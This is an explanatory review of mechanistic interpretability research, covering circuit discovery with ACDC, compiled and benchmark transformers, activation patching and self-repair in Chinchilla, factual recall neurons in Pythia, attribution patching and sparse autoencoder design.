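*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits. Conmy later worked on Gemma Scope at Google DeepMind. ACDC treats a model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the connections between them. Working backwards from the output, it replaces the signal along one edge at a time and measures how much the model's output changes. It deletes the edge if the change is below a chosen threshold. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit.

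The replacement signal can be zero or the model's activation on another input. Conmy and colleagues generally preferred the second, because zeroing an activation may put the model in a state that no real input would cause.

ACDC was tested on two compiled models, `frac_prevs` and a program that reverses a list, whose true circuits have 10 and 15 edges. It was also tested on three tasks in trained language models, where the reference was a circuit that human researchers had worked out. One task is to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, another is to work out who received a gift (indirect object identification), and the third involves argument names in Python documentation. The scores below summarise how well ACDC separated true edges from false ones over a range of thresholds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

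| Task | Type of model | Signal from another input | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | compiled | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| List reversal | compiled | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Python documentation | trained | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Later year | trained | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Indirect object | trained | 0.87 | 0.54 |

ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. When it used activations from a corrupted input instead, it did worse than chance on list reversal. But on all three tasks with trained language models, corrupted activations worked better than zeros. Zeros probably work well in compiled models because an unused dimension is normally zero there, so zeroing a signal removes it cleanly. Anyone who tuned ACDC only on Tracr models would have chosen the setting that works less well on language models.

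Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that the human-made reference circuits for the trained tasks probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. A low score could therefore result from a flaw in either the algorithm or the reference. Some failures are much easier to diagnose when the mechanism is known. For example, Conmy and colleagues also hand-built a tiny transformer in which either of two heads was enough to produce the output. ACDC found only one of them. When it removed the first head's connection, the second head kept the output unchanged, so ACDC discarded the first as unimportant.

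### Recovering programs from weights

Tracr compiles programs into weights, and another network might learn to do the reverse from enough examples. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each with Tracr. They trained a transformer to reconstruct each program from the compiled model's weight matrices.

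On 1,000 new programs, 26% of the decompiler's answers matched the original exactly and 73% computed the same function. Some of the inexact answers differed only trivially. For example, one used the absolute value of a count where the original replaced negative numbers with zero, which gives the same result because a count is never negative. But two programs with the same outputs may work differently, so the 73% does not measure how often the decompiler identified the mechanism.

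The method is also far from usable on real models. The decompiler had roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiled, and it had learned from sparse, orderly weights that look nothing like those of trained models. Thurnherr and Riesen add that even a correct short RASP program can take a person minutes to understand.

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) avoided the need for a decompiler by restricting what a transformer can learn. As in Tracr, each variable has its own part of the residual stream. Each standard head must use one variable for its keys, one for its queries and one to copy, and at each position it attends to a single token. Training begins with soft mixtures of the possible choices and gradually narrows each mixture to one option. The finished model converts directly into a Python program with identical behaviour.

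The learned programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of Weiss and colleagues' seven RASP tasks, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. Their lowest accuracy was 76%, on ranking tokens by frequency. On a standard test of finding names in news text, the learned program scored 76.1, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer. Learned programs performed poorly with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, and in the hardest setting they fell more than 50 percentage points behind an ordinary transformer.

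The programs were readable but often strange. One program sorted with over 99% accuracy, but it was about 300 lines long and relied on rules of thumb. For example, one of its heads attended to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling most later ones. A person would instead write the two-step sorting method that Tracr compiles. Friedman and colleagues knew that their framework could express exact solutions to many of the tasks, and they blamed the training process for not finding them.

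*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examined programs of this type on nine tasks. Some programs answered every sampled test correctly but failed on other inputs. The frequency-ranking programs could count correctly and still give wrong answers. The study could find such errors because the programs are explicit and have a limited set of possible inputs. Accuracy also sometimes fell during training as the soft choices became definite.

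### ALTA: what a transformer can do and what it learns

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced another Google DeepMind compiler and focused mainly on the gap between the algorithms transformers can implement and the ones they learn. ALTA extends Tracr's approach by allowing programs to contain loops, which the compiler implements by using the same weights in every layer. It also represents an MLP layer as a list of rules, where Tracr would use a lookup table with an entry for every combination of values. One ALTA program had more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but its compiled model needed fewer than 2,000 neurons per MLP layer.

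That program solves SCAN, a test that requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The compiled model answered every example correctly. Another compiled model added numbers of up to 50 digits without error in a sample of cases. Ordinary transformers often fail at such tasks when the test inputs are longer than the training inputs. These results show that the architecture does not prevent success.

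Shaw and colleagues compared compiled and trained models most closely on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. One ALTA program, which works for strings of any length, moves along the string one position per layer and switches its answer at each 1. Another counts all the ones in a single layer and looks up whether the total is even.

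Transformers trained in the usual way on strings of up to 20 digits behaved like the second program. They could handle somewhat longer strings, but not strings with more ones than appeared in training, as if the lookup table had no entry for the total. When Shaw and colleagues trained the MLP layers on the intermediate steps of the first program and compiled the remaining weights, the model handled longer strings correctly. On SCAN, transformers trained in the usual way also failed the difficult tests, even with up to 256 layers each for reading the input and writing the output.

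A compiled model is good evidence that a transformer can carry out an algorithm, but poor evidence that a trained transformer uses that algorithm. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that ALTA shares this limitation with Tracr.

### Training models to follow a known circuit

Testing interpretability methods takes many models, and RASP is awkward to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer assembled 121 programs with their compiled transformers. They had hoped language models would write most of the programs, but GPT-4-turbo, one of the best available in 2024, solved only 57 of 101 tasks in RASP, compared with 96% in Python. People had to write the rest. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommended the collection for testing methods but not for developing them, because Tracr's weights are so unlike those of trained models.

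In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tackled that last problem by training new transformers from data while forcing them to follow the compiled model's circuit. They considered Lindner and colleagues' compression inadequate because components that are entirely zero in the compiled model remain in the compressed one.

`frac_prevs` can illustrate the technique, interchange intervention training. The compiled model runs on "x a c x" and on "a x x x". The first run is then repeated, but with the output of the first MLP layer, which marks each "x", replaced by that layer's output from the second run. The model now outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, the correct result for the second input. The new transformer undergoes the same replacement and is penalised if its output differs from the compiled model's. After enough of these exchanges, the new model's first MLP layer must carry the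 same information as the compiled one's.

This still lets the rest of the new model influence the answer, and Gupta and colleagues found that it did. Their stricter version also exchanges the outputs of components outside the circuit, and penalises the model if its answer changes at all. Models trained this way had weights distributed much like those of ordinary transformers. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components' outputs with their averages, only components in the circuit mattered, but some outside it also mattered when outputs were set to zero. They note that the circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

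InterpBench contains 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr circuits. On the 16 used for the main comparison, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to switch off. Conmy and colleagues had found the two roughly level in a smaller comparison. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from the best of the faster methods, which estimate an edge's importance from gradients. A simpler gradient method did poorly, but this may reflect the benchmark more than the method. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models followed their circuits perfectly.

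Researchers were still building on the collection in 2026, when *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* described an attempt to add 30 programs from Thurnherr and Scheurer's set. Only eight were added. One took too long to compile, and the transformers trained for the other 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. Realistic models with known circuits are still hard to produce, even for small algorithms.

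In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of the models to test whether AI agents could explain a circuit that someone had already located. The agent observes a component, proposes what it does, and writes code to test the proposal by intervening on the model. The artificial circuits have an advantage here over famous circuits in real language models, because an agent may remember explanations of the famous ones from published papers.

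Khan and colleagues tried four language models, and the best assigned 79% of components to the correct category out of five. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. Descriptions of the overall task were right at most 83% of the time, but written explanations of individual components scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They failed more often when testing them, because their plans were incomplete, their code did not run, or they left questions unresolved. Khan and colleagues also tried two agents on a 10-component arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model, and the better agent explained eight components correctly.

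Sharkey and colleagues list compiled models and interchange training among the ways to check methods against known explanations. But the known circuits are still very small, with an average of two components in Khan and colleagues' test. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares methods across a wider range of models and tasks, describes InterpBench's tasks as relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, while a language model performs many with the same weights. Gupta and colleagues therefore did not test sparse autoencoders on their models, which have too few features to show superposition.

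## 2023 to early 2024: tracing mechanisms in trained models

While other researchers used compiled transformers, the DeepMind team studied models trained on data. Most of its experiments relied on *activation patching*, which tests whether a component matters to an answer by replacing its output with its output on a different input. ACDC, the circuit-search algorithm, applies a version of this test to connections one at a time.

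### Activation patching

Suppose a model continues "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain", and the same prompt about Beijing with "China". To find out whether a certain attention head contributes to "Spain", a researcher can take four steps:

1. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt and record its *logit* for "Spain", the raw score that softmax later turns into a probability.
2. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and save the head's output.
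3. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one. All later layers then calculate as usual from the altered residual stream.
4. Compare the new logit for "Spain" with the original.

If the logit falls sharply, the head was carrying information that distinguishes Barcelona from Beijing. If it stays the same, the head may still do something both prompts require, such as recognising that the answer should be a country. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can detect. A researcher can also insert the head's Barcelona output into the Beijing run, which tests whether the head is enough to restore "Spain", rather than whether the model needs it.

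A component can affect the answer directly, by adding to the final logits, or indirectly, by supplying information to later components. Suppose head X adds 3 to the logit for "Spain" on the Barcelona prompt and 0 on the Beijing prompt, and a later head, Y, reads X's output and adds the same amount again. The original logit is 3 + 3 = 6. Patching X reduces it to 0 + 0 = 0, so X has a *total effect* of 6. If the researcher patches only X's contribution to the final logits, and Y still reads X's original output, the logit is 0 + 3 = 3, so X has a *direct effect* of 6 − 3 = 3.

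### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Researchers had developed these methods on small models. The best-known circuit study, on indirect object identification, used a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, July 2023) applied the methods to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters.

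They chose multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from school biology to accounting. Each prompt lists four answers labelled (A) to (D) and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. Choosing the letter turned out to be a skill in itself. The table shows the accuracy of three Chinchilla models, scored either on the letter or on the text of the answer:

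| Parameters | Letter | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model apparently stored some of the answers but could not match them to letters. Only the largest model beat chance on an artificial test that involved finding the option identical to a given word fragment, which required no knowledge. Lieberum and colleagues therefore studied how Chinchilla finds the letter of the right answer rather than how it retrieves the answer itself.

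The researchers first measured direct effects, which takes little compute because a single run is enough to measure every component. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so multiplying that output by the matrix that produces the logits gives the component's contribution to each letter. Across 128 questions, 32 of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads and 13 of its 80 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. When the researchers patched all 45 components at once, using activations from a question with a different answer, the model mostly gave that question's answer letter.

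The most interesting of the 32 were the "correct letter" heads, which appear to work in three steps:

1. Earlier heads at the end of the prompt attend to the text of the correct answer and copy information about it to the final position.
2. The correct letter heads use this information to attend to the matching label, for example "C".
3. They copy that letter to the output and raise its logit.

Chinchilla's heads attend to the answer labels themselves. Each label comes before its own answer, so it cannot contain information about that answer, although the labels after (A) may contain information about earlier answers. Chinchilla could have used a mechanism more like an induction head, first copying each label onto the text that follows it and then reading the letter off the correct answer's text. Lieberum and colleagues did not confirm every step in Chinchilla's actual mechanism.

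Some of the other heads attended about equally to all four labels, and some attended mostly to the same label whatever the answer was. Most of the 13 MLP layers helped strongly with only one or two letters. Chinchilla's benchmark score thus depended partly on components that could not have solved the task in general.

### What the correct letter heads look for

Lieberum and colleagues also studied what information the correct letter heads in Chinchilla use to determine where to attend. Each head compares query and key vectors, which have 128 dimensions. The researchers collected these heads' queries and keys on 1,024 questions, subtracted the averages, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which they varied most.

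Three directions captured about 65–80% of the variation. When patched into the model, attention patterns calculated from these three directions alone worked as well as the full patterns. In the most influential head, the keys for the four labels formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, the arrangement that keeps four points equally far apart. The queries for each correct answer pointed towards the matching cluster, though less cleanly.

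The directions might encode a label's position in the list, such as "third item", or the letter itself, such as "C". In ordinary questions C is always third, so Lieberum and colleagues altered the prompts to separate the two explanations. Removing the introductory sentence or changing the punctuation between answers made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the heads hardly seemed to contribute.

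The explanation "third item" was therefore partly right. With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the original directions but were shorter, which weakens the head's preference for one label. Lieberum and colleagues also tried to describe the heads in a few lines of code, with names such as `correct_item_num` for the query. They concluded that these names were only approximately correct, unlike those in a compiled transformer, where a program defines each variable and its name fully describes it. They also concluded that predicting how a head would treat unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D probably required working with the vectors themselves.

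Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for two of the patching results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. And when the correct answer was B, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect, as if they made the right answer less likely. The researchers suspected that other parts of the model were compensating for the patches.

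### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, also from July 2023, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found such compensation in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They had set out to automate experiments like ACDC's. Using 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they measured each layer's effect on the model's most likely next token.

McGrath and colleagues found that, on most prompts and in most layers, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would cause. It should do at least that much damage, because later layers that depend on the removed one should also work less well. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with outputs from other prompts, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. They called this response the Hydra effect, after the monster of Greek myth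 that grows new heads when it loses one.

They also found that late MLP layers often lower the logit of the leading token. When an attention layer that raises this logit is removed, these MLP layers lower it less, which also reduces the effect of the removal.

The example with heads X and Y shows how either response can hide a component's importance. Head X again contributes 3, and the table gives the result for three versions of Y:

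| What Y does | Logit, X intact | Logit, X patched | Direct effect of X | Total effect of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats X | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Replaces X if X is missing | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cancels X | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 3 | 0 |

In practice, the two responses together restored only part of the lost logit, about 70% in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. The responses were also very regular. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how strongly later layers compensated, and almost all of the response came from the MLP layers.

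This undermines the usual reading of a patching experiment. A component with a small total effect may do nothing, or it may do something important that another part of the model can replace. Patching also changes the computation the researcher wants to understand, because layer 20 makes its larger contribution only after the intervention. An algorithm that removes components in order of their total effect can therefore discard a part that the intact model relies on, as ACDC did in the hand-built transformer with two interchangeable heads. Measuring direct effects does not solve the problem, because it misses components that only pass information on, and a later MLP layer may undo part of the measured effect.

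Researchers who had seen backup heads in GPT-2 suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because DeepMind had trained their model without dropout. They speculated that training sometimes breaks components by accident and so favours models that can cope, but did not test the idea. Since they worked with whole layers, they could not say which heads took over or what those heads responded to. Later papers took up the question, including *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

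### Fact Finding: how a model looks up an athlete's sport

In its next large project, the team studied models at the level of individual neurons. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer a mechanism that they expected to involve superposition. They chose factual recall because a language model benefits from storing as many facts as it can, and probably stores more facts than it has neurons.

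They studied Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, on prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The data covered 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model predicted with more than 50% confidence. Google DeepMind's second post in the series describes the circuit, which closely matches the route to "basketball" suggested earlier as a guess:

1. Attention heads in the first two layers, numbered 0 and 1, bring the parts of the name together at its last token.
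2. MLP layers 2 to 6 convert the combined name into a representation of the athlete, from which a linear probe can read the sport.
3. Later heads, above all head 20 in layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

The team tested this account by removing the parts of the model it left out. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with a probe built from the weights of head 20 reduced accuracy from 100% to 98%. When the team also removed attention from layer 2 onwards and stopped after layer 6, accuracy was still 85%. The model also looked up the sport when it saw only the athlete's name. The lookup therefore took place mostly in five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, and the remaining task was to explain how those layers did it.

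### Two explanations that failed

The five layers have to recognise combinations of names. "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" both indicate basketball, but "Michael Duncan" doesn't necessarily. A single neuron can detect a full name by calculating ReLU(*Michael* + *Jordan* − 1), the same method that Tracr uses in its lookup tables. Giving each athlete a separate neuron would take too many neurons, so the team's first hypothesis was that each neuron detects many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron that detects both Jordan and Duncan would also wrongly respond to "Tim Jordan", but these errors would average out across the neurons.

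Google DeepMind's third post reports tests of three predictions from this hypothesis, and all three failed:

- The layers should work independently, since each neuron reads the name directly. But cutting the connections between them substantially reduced performance, especially the connections from layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects of removing individual neurons were almost uncorrelated from one fact to another. The exception was a pair of facts that were both years.
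- The neurons that pass the sport to head 20 should themselves detect the combination of names. In the typical case, their own calculations accounted for only about 23% of the effect, so earlier neurons must have done much of the work.

The third test used a simple formula. If *f* is a neuron's average activation on a group of names, the team calculated:

`f(Michael Jordan) − f(Michael, other surname) − f(other first name, Jordan) + f(neither)`

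The result is 1 for a neuron that responds only to the full name (1 − 0 − 0 + 0), and 0 for a neuron that adds up evidence from the two names. The team compared the result before and after each neuron's non-linear function, which let them separate neurons that detect a combination from those that amplify an earlier detection. They warned against relying too heavily on the experiment because it was complicated and involved many subjective choices.

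The second hypothesis divided the work into two stages. Early layers would first scramble each name into a nearly random vector, as a hash function does in computing, and later layers would look up the sport from the scrambled version. Scrambling would help because the input is roughly a sum of two name vectors, and sums have an awkward property:

`(Michael + Jordan) + (Tim + Duncan) = (Michael + Duncan) + (Tim + Jordan)`

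If a neuron takes these sums as input and exceeds its threshold for both real players, it must also exceed it for at least one of the invented names. This is not guaranteed once the names are scrambled.

If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance until the lookup began, then improve suddenly. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from about 50%, against a chance level of 33%, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. The layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do. However, they broke up the additive structure of names more than the same layers did with their weights shuffled. The team concluded that the strict version of the hypothesis was false and that a looser one might be true, but found the looser one very hard to test.

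One neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, did usually respond more to baseball players than to other athletes, and removing it made the model worse at predicting baseball. But in ordinary text it also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", so a name based only on the athlete data would have been wrong.

### Why memorised facts resist explanation

In the third post, the team says it "mostly failed" in its more ambitious aim. In the fourth, Google DeepMind argues that the task, and not only the methods, may be responsible. An algorithm that follows general rules has intermediate results that a person might recognise. An image classifier, for example, can use edges, which occur in many images and help to identify new ones. But knowing which team LeBron James plays for is little help in guessing another player's team. If a task is pure memorisation, no general property of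 the input leads to the answer, so there may be no meaningful intermediate step to find.

A researcher can describe any neuron exactly with a lookup table of its output for every athlete, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. Adding up these tables for 50,000 neurons reproduces the model's answers but does not make them any easier to understand.

The argument does not prove that the circuit is uninterpretable. Athletes' names are not a pure test of factual recall, since a surname alone gives some indication of the sport, and the team acknowledged that the calculation might have some other kind of structure. They also had only 1,500 facts for studying layers of about 10,000 neurons each, and they gave up after six or seven person-months of full-time work. More recently, researchers found neurons tied to specific people and things in Qwen2.5-7B and confirmed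 their effects by intervening on them. The signals were weaker and less consistent in the other models they tried, so this more encouraging result does not hold everywhere, and the Pythia result may not either.

Nanda and colleagues recommended treating the early layers as a large table that converts names into representations, and studying what those representations contain and how later layers use them. They saw the failure as evidence against fully reverse-engineering a language model, though not against more selective uses of interpretability. Nanda later described the results as fairly negative, but thought the lesson had improved the research he did afterward.

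### AtP*: patching billions of components

Patching individual neurons also takes a lot of compute, because each neuron needs a separate run of the model at every token position. Patching every neuron in Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) examined a shortcut called attribution patching (AtP), which Nanda had described in 2022.

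AtP uses the *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the model's score changes as an activation changes. Training already relies on an efficient procedure, the backward pass, that calculates the gradient for every activation at once. The estimated effect of patching a component is:

`effect ≈ (activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt) · gradient`

If a neuron's activation is 2 on the Barcelona prompt and 5 on the Beijing prompt, and the gradient is −0.1, the estimated effect is 3 × −0.1 = −0.3. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component. A researcher can then check the few hundred or few thousand components with the largest estimates by patching them. This check reveals any component whose effect AtP has overestimated, but it misses important components whose estimates are close to zero. Kramár and colleagues found two common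 causes of such misses.

The first is *saturation*. AtP assumes the gradient stays the same over the whole change, but softmax is nearly flat when one token has almost all the attention. Suppose a token's score exceeds its only rival's by 10, which gives it 99.995% of the weight. If patching reverses the scores, the weight drops almost to zero. But the gradient at the starting point is only about 0.000045, so AtP predicts a drop of 20 × 0.000045, or less than 0.1%. Recalculating the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, fixes this. For all queries and keys together, the fix takes less compute than two extra runs.

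The second cause is *cancellation* between direct and indirect effects, which self-repair can produce. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total of 1. If AtP overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it calculates 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true total. Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the estimate once for each layer while blocking the gradient through that layer. Blocking the layer responsible for the −9 raises the component's estimate to 10. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates. It needs one backward pass per layer, or about 80 for a model as deep as Chinchilla, which is far fewer than 2.7 billion runs.

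AtP with both remedies is called AtP*. Kramár and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, including patching components in groups and patching random subsets, on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They scored each method by the total computation needed to find and confirm the most important components. Plain AtP clearly beat the alternatives, and the remedies improved it further, particularly the one for attention. AtP did only slightly worse on two unrelated pieces of text than on matched prompts. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs of prompts, because cancellation tended to affect different components in different pairs.

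AtP* can miss important components, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check that patches random groups of the remaining components and calculates how large an overlooked effect could plausibly be. They did not test whether AtP* finds the same circuits as human researchers. Because AtP* approximates the total effect, it has most of the problems that the Hydra effect causes for patching, although GradDrop may reduce them.

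### From components to directions

AtP* greatly reduced the compute needed to find important neurons, at a time when the team was losing confidence that neurons were worth finding. Kramár and colleagues wrote that splitting a model's signals into neurons did not seem to produce meaningful parts, and that finding meaningful parts probably required finding the right directions in activation space. Lieberum and colleagues had similarly observed in 2023 that researchers had become good at tracing where information flows through a circuit, but were much slower at working out what that information is. They tried to identify it in the correct letter heads using three directions, but they had to extract these by hand for a single task, and the directions' meaning changed when the labels did.

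Sparse autoencoders offered a way to find such directions automatically, by learning a large dictionary of them from a model's activations. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda presented them as a tool for resolving superposition. He said the field needed to divide models into units that are "independently meaningful" and that researchers can study in isolation. Heads and neurons often had not met these criteria.

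The case against using neurons as units of analysis now looks less clear than it did in 2024. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons can describe a model's calculations with as few active parts as sparse autoencoders do, and used gradients to trace circuits through them. Nanda and colleagues also didn't expect autoencoders to solve the problem they had failed to solve in *Fact Finding*. They guessed that an autoencoder's dictionary might list "first name is Michael" and "plays basketball" without explaining how the weights compute the second from the first.

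They were nevertheless enthusiastic about using autoencoders to study the representations themselves. In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on how the autoencoders work.

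## 2024: sparse autoencoders and the team's two redesigns

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns from unlabelled activations. The DeepMind team published two new designs in 2024, Gated SAEs in April and JumpReLU SAEs in July. The standard training method biases an SAE to underestimate how strongly each direction is present, and both designs correct this.

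### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder of an SAE takes an activation *x* and calculates one number for each entry in the dictionary. Researchers call the entries *latents*, and a latent is active if its number is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its number and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction of the activation, *x̂*:

`f = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b_dec) + b_enc)`

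`x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec`

Here *f* is the list of latent values, and the columns of `W_dec` are the directions. The encoder subtracts a constant vector, `b_dec`, and the decoder adds it back. The constants in `b_enc` raise or lower each latent's reading before ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

As an example, take activations with two dimensions and a dictionary of three latents. Let all the constants be zero, and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. For the activation (1.8, 2.6), the encoder calculates:

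| Latent | Direction | Reading | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | (0.8, 0.6) | 3 | 3 |
| American | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| cookery | (0, −1) | −2.6 | 0 |

The decoder returns 3 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.6), the original activation. The SAE has rewritten the coordinates 1.8 and 2.6, which are hard to interpret on their own, as three units of "basketball" and one of "American". For the activation (0, −2), only "cookery" would be active, with a value of 2.

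The latents in a real SAE are unlabeled, so researchers guess what each one represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Real SAEs also have far more latents. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 131,072 or 196,608 latents on Gemma 7B, one of Google's openly available models. Often only a few dozen of these latents were active on a given token.

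Standard training minimises this loss:

`loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)`

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the *L1 penalty*, the sum of the latent values multiplied by a coefficient λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of latents, and none of them would need to correspond to anything recognisable.

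Researchers would prefer to penalise L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes only in whole steps and has no useful gradient for training, so they use the L1 penalty instead. They also fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the output by halving the latent values and doubling the lengths of the directions.

### The work of 2023

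The general problem of sparse dictionary learning is decades old. In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, applied SAEs to it in language models, building on earlier work by Lee Sharkey. They argued that if a model stores its features in superposition, a researcher may be able to recover them by looking for directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild each activation.

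In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) applied the method to a one-layer transformer. The layer had 512 neurons, and the SAE found more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary page for the paper. Much of the DeepMind team's training method came from this paper.

An SAE's encoder computes each latent with only one multiplication and a ReLU, and iterative search algorithms find better sparse combinations from the same dictionary. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker method because a language model is unlikely to run an iterative search on its own activations, so a more powerful method might find "features" that the model itself cannot extract.

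### Two scores

Researchers compared SAEs mainly on how few latents they used and how much worse the language model predicted text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the true activation.

In the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 7B, one of the team's standard SAEs had an L0 of 27.8. The model's prediction loss was 2.54 with the true activations and 3.03 with the reconstructions, a *delta loss* of 0.49. Replacing the activations with zeros raised the loss to 19.59. The SAE therefore avoided 97% of the damage that zeros would do, a figure that researchers call *loss recovered*:

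`1 − (3.03 − 2.54) / (19.59 − 2.54) ≈ 0.97`

This percentage can make an SAE look better than it is, because the baseline is zeroing the residual stream, which destroys almost everything the model has calculated. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI reported that their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

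### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty is lower when latent values are smaller, whether or not fewer latents are active. Consider one isolated latent whose direction has length one. If its true size is *a* and the SAE reports *f*, the loss is:

`(a − f)² + λf`

The slope of this loss with respect to *f* is −2(*a* − *f*) + λ. Setting the slope to zero gives the best value:

`f = a − λ/2`

If *a* is below λ/2, the best value is zero. Otherwise the SAE outputs a value that is too small by λ/2. With λ = 1 and *a* = 1, for instance, the correct value of 1 has a loss of 0 + 1 = 1, while 1/2 has a loss of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so training favours 1/2.

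In the basketball example, λ = 1 would reduce the two active latents from 3 and 1 to 2.5 and 0.5. The reconstruction becomes (1.7, 1.9) instead of (1.8, 2.6). The ratio between the latents also changes, from 3:1 to 5:1, so multiplying both by the same factor cannot restore their original values.

Statisticians had long known that L1 penalties have this effect, and Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey drew attention to it in SAEs in February 2024. On the DeepMind team's measure of reconstruction size, where 1 means no bias, the standard SAE with an L0 of 27.8 scored 0.88, and a sparser one at the same layer, trained with a larger λ, scored 0.77.

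### Gated SAEs

An encoder has to decide which latents are active and estimate how large they are. Only the first decision needs a sparsity penalty. A Gated SAE separates the two, so that the penalty does not act on the estimates:

`gate = 1 if W_gate · (x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0, otherwise 0`

`size = ReLU(W_mag · (x − b_dec) + b_mag)`

`f = gate × size`

`W_mag` is a copy of `W_gate` with each row multiplied by a learned positive number, which saves parameters. For each latent, the gate and the size estimate therefore use the same direction, but their scales and cut-offs can differ.

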